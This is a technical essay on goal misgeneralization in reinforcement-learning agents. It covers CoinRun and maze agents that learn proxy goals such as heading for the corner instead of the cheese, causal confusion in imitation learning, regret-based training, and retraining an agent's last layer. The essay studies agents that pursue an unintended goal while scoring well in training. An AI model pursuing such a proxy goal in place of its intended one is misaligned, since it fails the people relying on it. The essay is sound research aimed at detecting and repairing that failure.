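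Someone would have to recognize such ties, though. A commenter on the post pointed out that people can match responses only on how good they look after careful inspection, which is not quite the same as how good they are. The person who replied agreed, saying that ties can reduce reliance on features that mislead people at a quick look, but not on features that still mislead them after careful inspection.

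## Where does the comparison between counterexamples and episodes break down?

A disambiguating episode is only roughly equivalent to a counterexample, because agents and classifiers learn differently in several ways. Some of these differences should raise the share of disambiguating episodes that an agent needs, some should lower it, and others should only affect how researchers measure it.

### A label gives the right answer, but a reward does not

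A photograph of a puffin in a forest comes with the label "waterbird", so even a network that confidently answers "landbird" can learn from it which way to change its answer. A CoinRun agent that runs past a misplaced coin gets 0 points and no sign that touching the coin would have earned 10. The agent can't learn from the reward to go for the coin until it happens to touch a misplaced one.

A single decision shows the size of this effect. Suppose an agent heads for the coin with probability q and for the end of the level with probability 1 − q, and gets a reward of 1 only for the coin. Let z be the log-odds of heading for the coin, so that q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The expected reward is q, which rises at rate q(1 − q) as z increases. A classifier that gives probability q to the correct label has a log loss of −log q, which falls at rate 1 − q as the log-odds of that label increase. The gradient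 from the reward is therefore only q times as large as the gradient from a label.

| Initial chance of the better choice | Pull from a label | Pull from a reward | Training time to reach 50%, reward relative to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 4.3 times |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 19 times |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 128 times |

To learn as quickly as the classifier, the agent would need a share of disambiguating episodes that is larger by the factor in the last column. Real training is more complicated, because the ordinary levels also affect the policy and most optimizers rescale the gradients.

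Failed episodes still provide some training signal. Many algorithms compare each episode's return with an estimate of the expected return, and make the episode's actions less likely if its return is lower. This discourages the proxy goal without showing the agent what to do instead, and the effect stops once the estimate has fallen to the return the agent gets.

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recorded episodes and never acts during training, so it doesn't need to make lucky discoveries. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), Gupta, Rudner and colleagues trained such agents on a small traffic game. A tile in the corner of the image flashed yellow whenever the vehicle ahead had stopped, and obeying the tile instead of the traffic light was the best policy for 98% of the data points. The agent still learned to do without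 the tile, but it took four times as many training steps as an agent trained on images without it. The two-weight model of slow correction gives a slowdown of about 13 times for 2% counterexamples.

Gupta and colleagues also trained agents on recordings from a maze, 6,000 with the goal in the top right corner and 200 with the goal in a random place, so the disambiguating share was about 3%. The agents gradually got better at finding randomly placed goals. They eventually earned about the same reward as agents that practised more on examples with high error or uncertainty, but took twice as long. In the similar corner environment, agents that had to explore for themselves needed a share of about 10%. The difference is in the expected direction, but the mazes and algorithms also differed, and Gupta and colleagues tested only one mixture.

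Exploration can't explain all the differences between mazes. In the cheese-on-a-dish environment, an episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches the dish. In the corner environment, a mouse that reaches the corner can keep wandering until the 128-step limit and may come across the cheese. This should make the dish the harder proxy goal to unlearn, yet agents unlearned it with only about a tenth of the share of distinguishing levels they needed for the corner.

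### The share of levels is not the share of experience

A classifier trains on every counterexample in its dataset, whatever it currently predicts, but an agent's policy determines which parts of a level it sees. α can therefore overstate how much useful experience the agent gets.

Suppose α is 2% and the agent has a 10% chance of reaching the displaced goal on a disambiguating level. It then finds out that this goal earns a reward in 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2%, of episodes. Out of a million episodes, 20,000 are disambiguating, but the agent finds out about the reward in only 2,000. The table above already includes this chance of reaching the goal as q, so it should not be counted twice.

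The 10% chance of reaching the displaced goal also changes during training. If the agent becomes so good at running to the end that this chance falls to 1%, only 0.02% of episodes are informative. If it learns to seek the goal and reaches it 90% of the time, 1.8% are. An agent that succeeds early therefore gets more useful experience than one that fails early. This feedback could make the dose-response curve steeper for agents than for classifiers, and make the outcome near the threshold depend more on chance.

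*Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* (Lyle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that many algorithms learn spurious correlations when they explore too little. Some of these algorithms have been proven to learn near-optimal behaviour from a limited amount of experience.

An agent can also benefit from controlling its own experience, because it can create the evidence it lacks. Lyle and colleagues proposed an exploration strategy that lets the agent test its causal hypotheses by acting. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) describes an agent that is rewarded for actions that expose errors in a causal model of its environment. An agent that explores in this way might need a smaller share of disambiguating levels than the share of counterexamples a classifier needs.

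### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Imitation learning separates the effect of missing labels from the effect of an agent's choosing its own experience. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, supervised learning trains a network to predict an expert's action from what the expert saw. Every training example has a label, but once the network takes control, its own actions determine what it sees.

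de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on recorded drives can learn to brake when the light is on, mistaking an effect of braking for its cause. It predicts the recorded actions well but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the network brakes. The counterexamples are the moments when the driver starts or stops braking. At ten images a second, a three-second stop might provide only one image in which the driver brakes with the light off, against 29 with it on.

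De Haan and colleagues measured the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the observations in two control tasks and three Atari games. In Pong, this made the network better at predicting the expert's actions in held-out data but worse at playing. Performance without the previous action approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while a network that saw it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up.

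They also reproduce results from an earlier driving study in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's recent path had a lower prediction error on held-out driving than one without it (0.83 against 0.99). But it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision figures have wide error ranges. For the image classifiers, average held-out accuracy merely failed to reveal reliance on the spurious feature, whereas here the held-out score favored the network that drove worse.

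Researchers have described several versions of the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes networks that infer the expert's previous action from recent observations and repeat it. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learning to pick up a cup that always sits next to a bowl may learn to locate the bowl instead. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), similar confusion occurs when a system learns a reward function for robot tasks from people's preferences, even when people provide many comparisons.

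Causal confusion does not always occur when it could, although *GABRIL* (2025) still describes it as a common problem. Gupta and colleagues displayed the previous action on screen in 20 Atari games, and only a few of their offline agents became causally confused.

An agent can also correct the confusion by acting. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could use any subset of the input variables, ran it in the environment with different subsets, and used the returns to estimate which variables to keep. On both control tasks, tens of episodes closed most of the gap. A rival method needed about 1,500 episodes on one of them. The approach relies on inputs that separate causes from misleading variables, and it did worse when the researchers mixed the variables together.

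### A wrong goal may cost very little return

A rare failure can only slightly lower an agent's average return. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* formalizes this in a theorem. Returns are scaled between 0 and 1. The share of C-distinguishing levels is α in training and a larger β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. A policy is near-optimal if its average training return is within ε of the best possible.

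**Theorem 1.** If α ≤ ε, there is a near-optimal policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best possible return under the intended goal.

The proof constructs such a policy:

1. On every level, the policy does what is best for the proxy goal. On distinguishing levels, where there may be several equally good ways to do this, it chooses one that loses more than C under the intended goal.
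2. On non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, because any policy that is best for the proxy goal there is also best for the intended one.
3. On distinguishing levels it loses at most 1. These make up a share α of training, so the average training loss is at most α, which is no more than ε.
4. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of levels, so the average loss is more than βC.

For example, suppose α and ε are both 1%, C is 0.9, and every deployment level is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere can then come within 0.01 of the best training return but lose more than 0.9 in deployment.

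The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Another policy with the same training return might pursue the intended goal and make its mistakes elsewhere. The theorem also can't be used to predict the thresholds in the maze experiments, because nobody knows ε in advance. Longer training should make ε smaller, and the paper uses this to explain why agents on the dish levels gradually stopped pursuing the proxy goal at α = 0.1% when they trained for longer.

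Log loss, which most classifiers minimize, has no upper limit. Suppose 1% of training examples are counterexamples and a classifier gives their correct labels a probability of 1%. These examples add 0.01 × log(100) = 0.046 to the average loss. If the probability is one in a million, they add 0.138. By contrast, an agent that ignores the displaced goal in 1% of episodes loses at most 1% of its return, however firmly it pursues the proxy goal.

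A classifier that relies on the spurious feature can reduce its loss by being less confident. With 1% counterexamples, it does best by giving the label that the feature indicates a probability of 99%. Its average loss is then 0.056, or 8% of the loss from guessing between two classes. The agent's return falls by only 1%. With 0.1% counterexamples, the figures are 1.1% and 0.1%. By this measure, log loss penalizes reliance on the wrong feature about ten times as heavily as the agent's return does, so agents should need a larger share of counterexamples.

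### New levels leave less to memorize

An image classifier usually sees the same counterexamples many times and can memorize them. Agents that keep getting new mazes can't memorize them, so they should need a smaller share of counterexamples.

Supervised learning experiments that used fresh data throughout are therefore a better guide to these agents than those on Waterbirds. In the parity experiments of Qiu and colleagues, rare counterexamples delayed learning but did not prevent it, so a threshold measured in an agent after a fixed amount of training may not be permanent either.

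Some agents train on a fixed set of levels. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels for an average of 2,000 steps per level, so the agents probably saw many levels more than once and could have memorized where some of the misplaced coins were. Even so, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough for a large improvement.

Offline agents are even more like image classifiers, because they train repeatedly on the same recordings. In a racing game that showed the previous action on screen, Gupta and colleagues' agents earned about 40% more reward when they trained more on uncertain or high-error examples, and did better even with only 70% of the data. The other agents did not catch up with more training. Memorization could be one reason, but the experiment did not test for it.

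### Inability or a different goal?

Low worst-group accuracy can mean that a classifier relies on the spurious feature or that it can't recognize the core one. Low return is just as ambiguous, since a mouse that misses the cheese may have gone to the corner or got lost. If some failures come from inability, the share of counterexamples a learner needs can look larger than it is.

Agent experiments try to separate the two explanations. Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures in CoinRun separately from goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* scored agents on distinguishing levels as if the proxy goal were the real one. Across values of α, this proxy score generally rose where the intended return fell, as expected if the agents were competently pursuing the proxy goal.

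The agents also did well on ordinary levels, with one exception. In the keys environment, agents trained only on distinguishing levels had never seen a level with few keys and many chests, and they did worse on those levels. Training only on distinguishing levels can therefore create a new gap in an agent's abilities.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for whether a path comes from an agent heading for some goal or from a simple device that reacts only to what is directly in front of it. They tried the test on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a 99.99% probability that a path to the wrong square came from an agent, but only 7% for a path that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

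Some spurious correlations impair an agent's abilities without suggesting another goal. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that has encountered only heavy traffic during the day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic are correlated because both depend on the time of day. The car may drive badly in light daytime traffic, even though it isn't pursuing darkness or traffic.

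For classifiers, blanking out the spurious feature serves a similar purpose to the proxy score. The grey-background test on Waterbirds suggests that classifiers' inability to recognise the birds distorts that dose-response curve only slightly.

### One agent can learn two proxies

The agents in CoinRun and the mazes have two learned parts. The policy (or actor) chooses actions, and the value estimate (or critic) predicts how much reward will follow. Training uses the critic's predictions to identify which actions turned out better than expected.

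Langosco and colleagues tested what the CoinRun critic had learned by comparing its predictions for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

When the end wall was made permeable, the agent always kept moving right, even though the critic's prediction was highest just before the agent passed through the wall. If the actor had shared the critic's proxy, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The critic had apparently learned "be at the wall" and the actor "move right", and neither proxy involved the coin.

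It is unclear whether this should raise or lower the required share. Disambiguating levels might correct the actor before the critic, or the reverse, and a single α threshold would then hide that the two have different thresholds. A mistaken critic does not necessarily prevent the actor from learning the right goal, because the critic mainly provides a baseline for comparing returns. But it can make the training signal noisier and, in algorithms that partly replace actual returns with the critic's predictions, biased. Agents that choose actions directly from their value estimates, as Gupta and colleagues' do, have no separate actor, so this mismatch cannot arise.

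### How much of this is specific to agents?

One reply is that most of these differences also occur within supervised learning. Some classifiers train on fresh data and some agents train on fixed data, so memorization depends on the dataset, not on whether the learner is an agent. Classifiers also have a bounded score, accuracy, and one trained to maximize expected accuracy instead of minimizing log loss would have the same weak pull, q(1 − q), as the agent in the earlier calculation. Separating inability from misdirected competence is a measurement problem for both classifiers and agents.

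This reply is largely right, and it removes some reasons for expecting agents to differ from classifiers in general. But two differences remain. First, an agent trained by reward has to discover the better behaviour, whereas a classifier trained on expected accuracy still has a label that identifies the right answer, so training can directly raise the probability of that answer even if the classifier has never chosen it. Second, the agent's current policy determines which experience it gets next. A third difference, the separate proxies of actor and critic, remains only for algorithms that have both.

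The two remaining differences can occur separately. When Cruz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write reviews for a reward, the model had to discover which sentiment earned more, but its responses did not affect which prompts came next. Behavioural cloning provides the labels, but the network's actions affect what it sees once it takes control. Agents training in mazes must discover what earns reward, and their actions also affect what they see next.

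Researchers could measure the effect of discovery by keeping α fixed and starting some disambiguating episodes close to the displaced goal, so that agents reach it by chance more often. If discovery is the main obstacle, the required α should fall considerably. If it hardly changes, the slow correction seen in classifiers would be the better explanation.

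## Can the repairs for classifiers be used on agents?

Researchers have tried a close counterpart of group reweighting on agents in mazes, training them more often on levels where they fall short. Nobody appears to have tested last-layer retraining on an agent that pursues the wrong goal, but several experiments suggest when it might work.

### Weighting levels by regret

A low return does not always mean that an agent has done badly, because some levels don't allow a high one. Regret corrects for this. An agent's regret on a level θ is the best possible expected return minus the expected return of its own policy π:

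G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Suppose an agent in the cheese-in-the-corner maze always heads for the corner. After discounting, cheese 20 steps away is worth about 0.98.

| Level | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This agent can learn only from the middle level. Regret distinguishes that level from the others, but return doesn't, because it is zero on both of the last two levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also tried training on the levels with the lowest return. For most values of α, about 80% of the levels selected were impossible to solve, compared with 18% of ordinary levels. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

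Minimax expected regret is the objective of making the worst case as good as possible:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

Λ is any probability distribution over levels, and G(π; Λ) is the average regret under it. The objective has the same form as group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group, except that every level is its own group. Group DRO can usually use the loss itself instead of regret, since a good classifier's loss can approach zero in every group if the labels are reliable. Minimax regret doesn't require group labels, so nobody has to name the proxy goal or mark the distinguishing levels, but it does require the best possible return on each level.

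### What low regret guarantees

Theorem 1 in the same paper shows that an agent can pursue the proxy goal and still come close to the best training return, if distinguishing levels are rare enough. Theorem 2 rules this out when the objective is minimax regret.

**Theorem 2.** Suppose a policy's worst-case expected regret is within ε of the lowest any policy can achieve. Then, for every deployment distribution over the same set of levels, its expected return under the intended goal is within ε of the best possible.

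The proof is short:

1. The policy observes the whole level, so some policy is optimal on every level. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. The policy in the theorem then has a regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels.
3. The deployment distribution is one of these, and regret is the shortfall in return.

The result does not depend on α or the deployment share β. With ε at 1%, a policy that loses 0.9 on distinguishing levels cannot qualify, however rare those levels are in training. If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound is weaker because it allows for the regret that no single policy can avoid.

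The guarantee is strong mainly because it applies only to policies that already do well on every level. The theorem gives no method for finding such a policy, and it covers only levels that the training system can produce.

### How the methods choose levels

Both methods in the paper keep a buffer of 4,096 levels on which the agent has high estimated regret. Prioritized level replay alternates between two kinds of round:

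1. In a generating round, it draws new levels from the training mixture, runs the agent on them without training it, and keeps those with the highest estimated regret.
2. In a replay round, it picks levels from the buffer, favouring high regret, trains the agent on them and updates the estimates.

ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) adds a third kind of round, in which it makes 12 small random changes to each level it has just replayed, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It keeps the edited level if the agent's regret on it is high. In the main experiments, these changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one or vice versa.

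As the agent masters the ordinary levels, its regret on them falls and they drop out of the buffer. Distinguishing levels stay in the buffer as long as the agent pursues the proxy goal. The weights on the levels therefore adjust during training, as the weights on groups do in group DRO.

The researchers estimated regret in two ways. The first subtracts the agent's latest average return from the highest return any run has achieved on the level. The second uses a graph algorithm to compute the best possible return exactly, which is feasible in small mazes but not in most real tasks.

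### Results in the mazes

In the corner environment, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to produce agents that went for the cheese. Every regret-based method did so at 1%, and some did at lower shares. ACCEL with exact best returns was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

A run of 200 million training steps has about 6,100 replay rounds, and ACCEL generates new levels about as often. If each generating round draws 256 levels, a whole run at that lowest share includes only about 16 new distinguishing levels. ACCEL can edit these into many similar ones, which gives the agent more variety than replaying the same few. Training with replay alone was less robust at small shares. Classifiers can memorize a few heavily weighted images, and agents could memorize repeated levels in the same way.

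Regret-based training also remained effective in the cheese-on-a-dish environment when the researchers made the dish easier to see. The extra copies of the dish's grid, which had misled ordinary training, hardly affected how often the regret-based methods selected distinguishing levels. At the lowest shares of such levels, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did less to prevent the failure than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

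These comparisons hold the number of training steps fixed and do not count the extra runs needed to estimate regret. In the two cheese environments, a regret-based run took about 80 minutes on one processor, compared with 40 for ordinary training. There were also still some positions where the agents failed to reach the cheese.

### When the regret estimates are wrong

In the keys-and-chests environment, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from the highest return seen so far. With only 3 chests in a distinguishing level, an agent seldom gets a high return by luck. If the best possible return is close to 3 but no run has opened more than one chest, an agent that usually opens one has an estimated regret near zero and a true regret near 2. The level then looks mastered and drops out of the buffer. ACCEL also copies levels, and it made the problem worse by copying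 the wrong ones.

If an agent has never reached the displaced goal, a regret estimate based on its own runs is zero. This is another form of the discovery problem from the previous section. Using exact regret solves the selection problem, but the agent still has to come across the goal during replay.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate regret without a successful run. The estimate uses the critic's predictions of future reward, and is high when the agent reaches a state that looks promising and then does worse than predicted. The agents had to solve mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way, so the key matters in only a small share of levels. The new estimate improved on existing ones, particularly in large mazes.

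Mead and colleagues tested ability rather than goal misgeneralization, but their estimate might suit the corner maze well, because a critic that has learned to value the corner would predict reward there and be wrong when the cheese is elsewhere. The estimate could still fail because, to avoid rewarding impossible levels, the method gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. Those would include distinguishing levels on which the agent always misses the cheese.

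Language models offer another way to estimate regret. In *SPADE*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), one model writes training environments as computer programs and learns to solve them. It also writes a hint for each environment, and the estimated regret is its reward with the hint minus its reward without it. A model of 30 billion parameters trained this way scored an average of 5.3 points higher on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning than it did with the best fixed set of environments. These tests also measure ability. If a model pursued the same proxy goal with and without the hint, the estimated regret would be zero and the method would not detect the problem.

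### When no level distinguishes the goals

Replay cannot help at α = 0 because it can only repeat levels that the training mixture contains, just as group reweighting cannot help when a group is empty.

Editing can help if the edits can create distinguishing levels. When ACCEL could move the cheese to a random place, its agents learned to go for the cheese even at α = 0, with either way of estimating regret. The designer doesn't need to know that the corner is a proxy goal, but does have to let the edits change the cheese's position. For the original CoinRun agent, the equivalent would be a level editor that can move the coin.

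In another experiment, the researchers compared edits that kept a level's type with edits that reset it at random, making the level distinguishing only with probability α. The agents did better when edits kept the type. When edits reset it, most copies of a distinguishing level became ordinary again, so ACCEL could seldom make several distinguishing levels from one.

### When the reward is wrong in rare levels

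The paper assumes that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels, as most work on spurious correlations assumes that counterexamples are labeled correctly. But designers may not have thought about such levels, so reward errors are more likely there, and regret-based training would magnify these errors. Suppose a bug in 0.1% of levels rewards the agent for reaching the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. In ordinary training, an agent that ignores these levels loses at most 0.1% of its return. But an agent that correctly goes for the cheese has high regret on them according to the faulty reward, so replay would select them repeatedly.

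Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, considered the case where the designer has no reward function for the unusual levels. They trained a maze agent for 50 million steps with the cheese in a region at the upper right, then recorded 158 runs with the cheese anywhere in the maze. They had GPT-4 Turbo compare 1,800 pairs of these runs, judging each pair in both orders because it tended to choose whichever run came second. They trained a reward model on its answers, then trained the agent for another 25 million steps on the original levels, using the reward model in place of the original reward.

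At seven of the ten region sizes, the agent did better than one trained only on the original reward, with the largest gain at size 4. It gained nothing at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. On those levels, going to the corner and going to the cheese are the same behaviour, so even a perfect reward model would give both the same reward. The 158 runs had improved the reward, but to benefit from it the agent also needed training levels where the cheese was away from the corner.

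### Does a misled agent still represent the intended goal?

Last-layer retraining works on classifiers when the network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. An agent's final layer also turns features into scores, one for each possible action, so retraining it could work if the features contain what the agent needs to pursue the intended goal.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of Langosco's agents, which had trained with the cheese in a 5-by-5 region at the upper right. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three measures of distance, such as how far the cheese was from the point of separation, predicted the agent's choice 82.4% of the time. The agent seems to have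 learned both goals and to pursue one or the other depending on the maze.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the point of separation changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in 11% of cases. Changing one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage often sent the agent to another part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the corner, and moving the cheese itself was more effective than any such change.

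This agent therefore represented the cheese and used it to choose its moves. But its training had encouraged this by requiring it to find cheese within a region. Training with the cheese always in one square does not encourage it. In the original CoinRun agent, the critic's predictions did not noticeably depend on the coin.

Retraining the last layer may also fail when the network represents the cheese's location, because the agent must still work out a route there. A classifier that has detected a bird has little left to compute. If the agent's middle layers compute only the route to the corner, new weights on the last layer can't supply the route to the cheese.

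A network can also hold the right information without acting on it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. In simulation, the researchers kept the scene the same but named a different object in the instruction. The robots went for the object usually paired with the scene in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the named object in 0.5% to 13.0%. Yet in the two models examined this way, a linear classifier could identify the named object almost perfectly from the network's internal representation of the instruction.

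These robots resemble a classifier with good features and a badly weighted last layer, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The instruction names the object, so the model's representation of the instruction would be expected to contain that name too. Jiang and colleagues did not show that this information reaches the layers that choose the movements, and they note that their analysis does not establish the cause of the failure. The models had also learned mostly from demonstrations rather than rewards.

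### Retraining part of an agent, or all of it briefly

The experiment closest to last-layer retraining comes from Arnold and Sha (2023), in *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL*. They trained an agent on 70 versions of a simple game in which a block must jump over an obstacle at the right moment. The obstacle's position varied across versions. They then froze the agent's four feature layers and trained new output layers for the actor and the critic on another 70 versions.

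The new output layers learned poorly, and the agent did worse than one that started from random weights. However, a linear model trained on labelled examples predicted the correct action from the frozen features with 100% accuracy, so a good last layer existed. Reinforcement learning did not find it in the time allowed. Training the whole network worked. Arnold and Sha suggest that this made learning easier by giving similar features to situations that call for the same action.

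Their agent had no proxy goal, so the result is not direct evidence about goal misgeneralization. It does suggest fitting an agent's last layer to the correct actions, as one would with a classifier, instead of to rewards. That would also avoid the problem of discovery. Freezing can work in other settings, though, such as realistic indoor scenes, where agents with frozen features from ImageNet did better than agents that learned their features from scratch.

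The other option is to train the whole network briefly on balanced episodes, but Brown and Young (2026) give a reason for caution in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them for just as long to reach a different one. In tests with two objects, the agents still tended to value features of the first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued the second goal's new feature less.

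In these experiments, the second stage had only one object in each maze. Going for the old object never reduced the agent's reward, so training did little to stop the agent from valuing it. Balanced episodes would place the cheese away from the corner, which should correct the old goal more directly. The result is weaker evidence against balanced fine-tuning than against fine-tuning on episodes that reward the new goal but never make it conflict with the old one.

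The fine-tuning episodes also need to cover the situations the agent will meet later. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model that answered questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered questions marked A and refused identical questions marked B, while "Bob" did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on the A questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but lowered accuracy on the B questions from 40% to zero because it had selected Alice, who refuses them.

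Barzdukas and colleagues designed the model to fail this way, so it shows only that this failure is possible. But if an agent has learned several goals, retraining its last layer on a narrow set of episodes could also select a goal that fits those episodes and fails elsewhere.

### An experiment that would test it

A direct test could start with agents from the corner environment, trained at values of α where ordinary training fails, including zero. The researchers would freeze all of each network except its final policy layer, then retrain that layer on mazes, half of which have the cheese away from the corner. One version would use correct moves from a shortest-path program as labels. Another would use only rewards, and would also need to retrain the critic's final layer, since the critic may have learned a proxy of its own. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent could misgeneralize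 even if its critic had learned the true values, so correcting the critic alone might not be enough.

Three comparisons would help interpret the results: doing the same retraining on a network with random features, retraining on the same number of unbalanced episodes, and briefly training the whole network on the balanced episodes. The tests should use new mazes and record both the proxy score and the return.

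| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Retraining the last layer works with labels and with rewards | The agent had the right features but weighted them badly |
| It works with labels but not with rewards | The features were adequate, but rewards were too weak a signal |
| It fails, but brief training of the whole network works | The earlier layers did not compute routes to the cheese, but could learn to quickly |
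| Both fail, but long training on balanced mazes works | The agent had learned little that helps with the intended goal |

Repeating the test with 10, 100 and 1,000 balanced mazes would show how much disambiguating data the repair needs.
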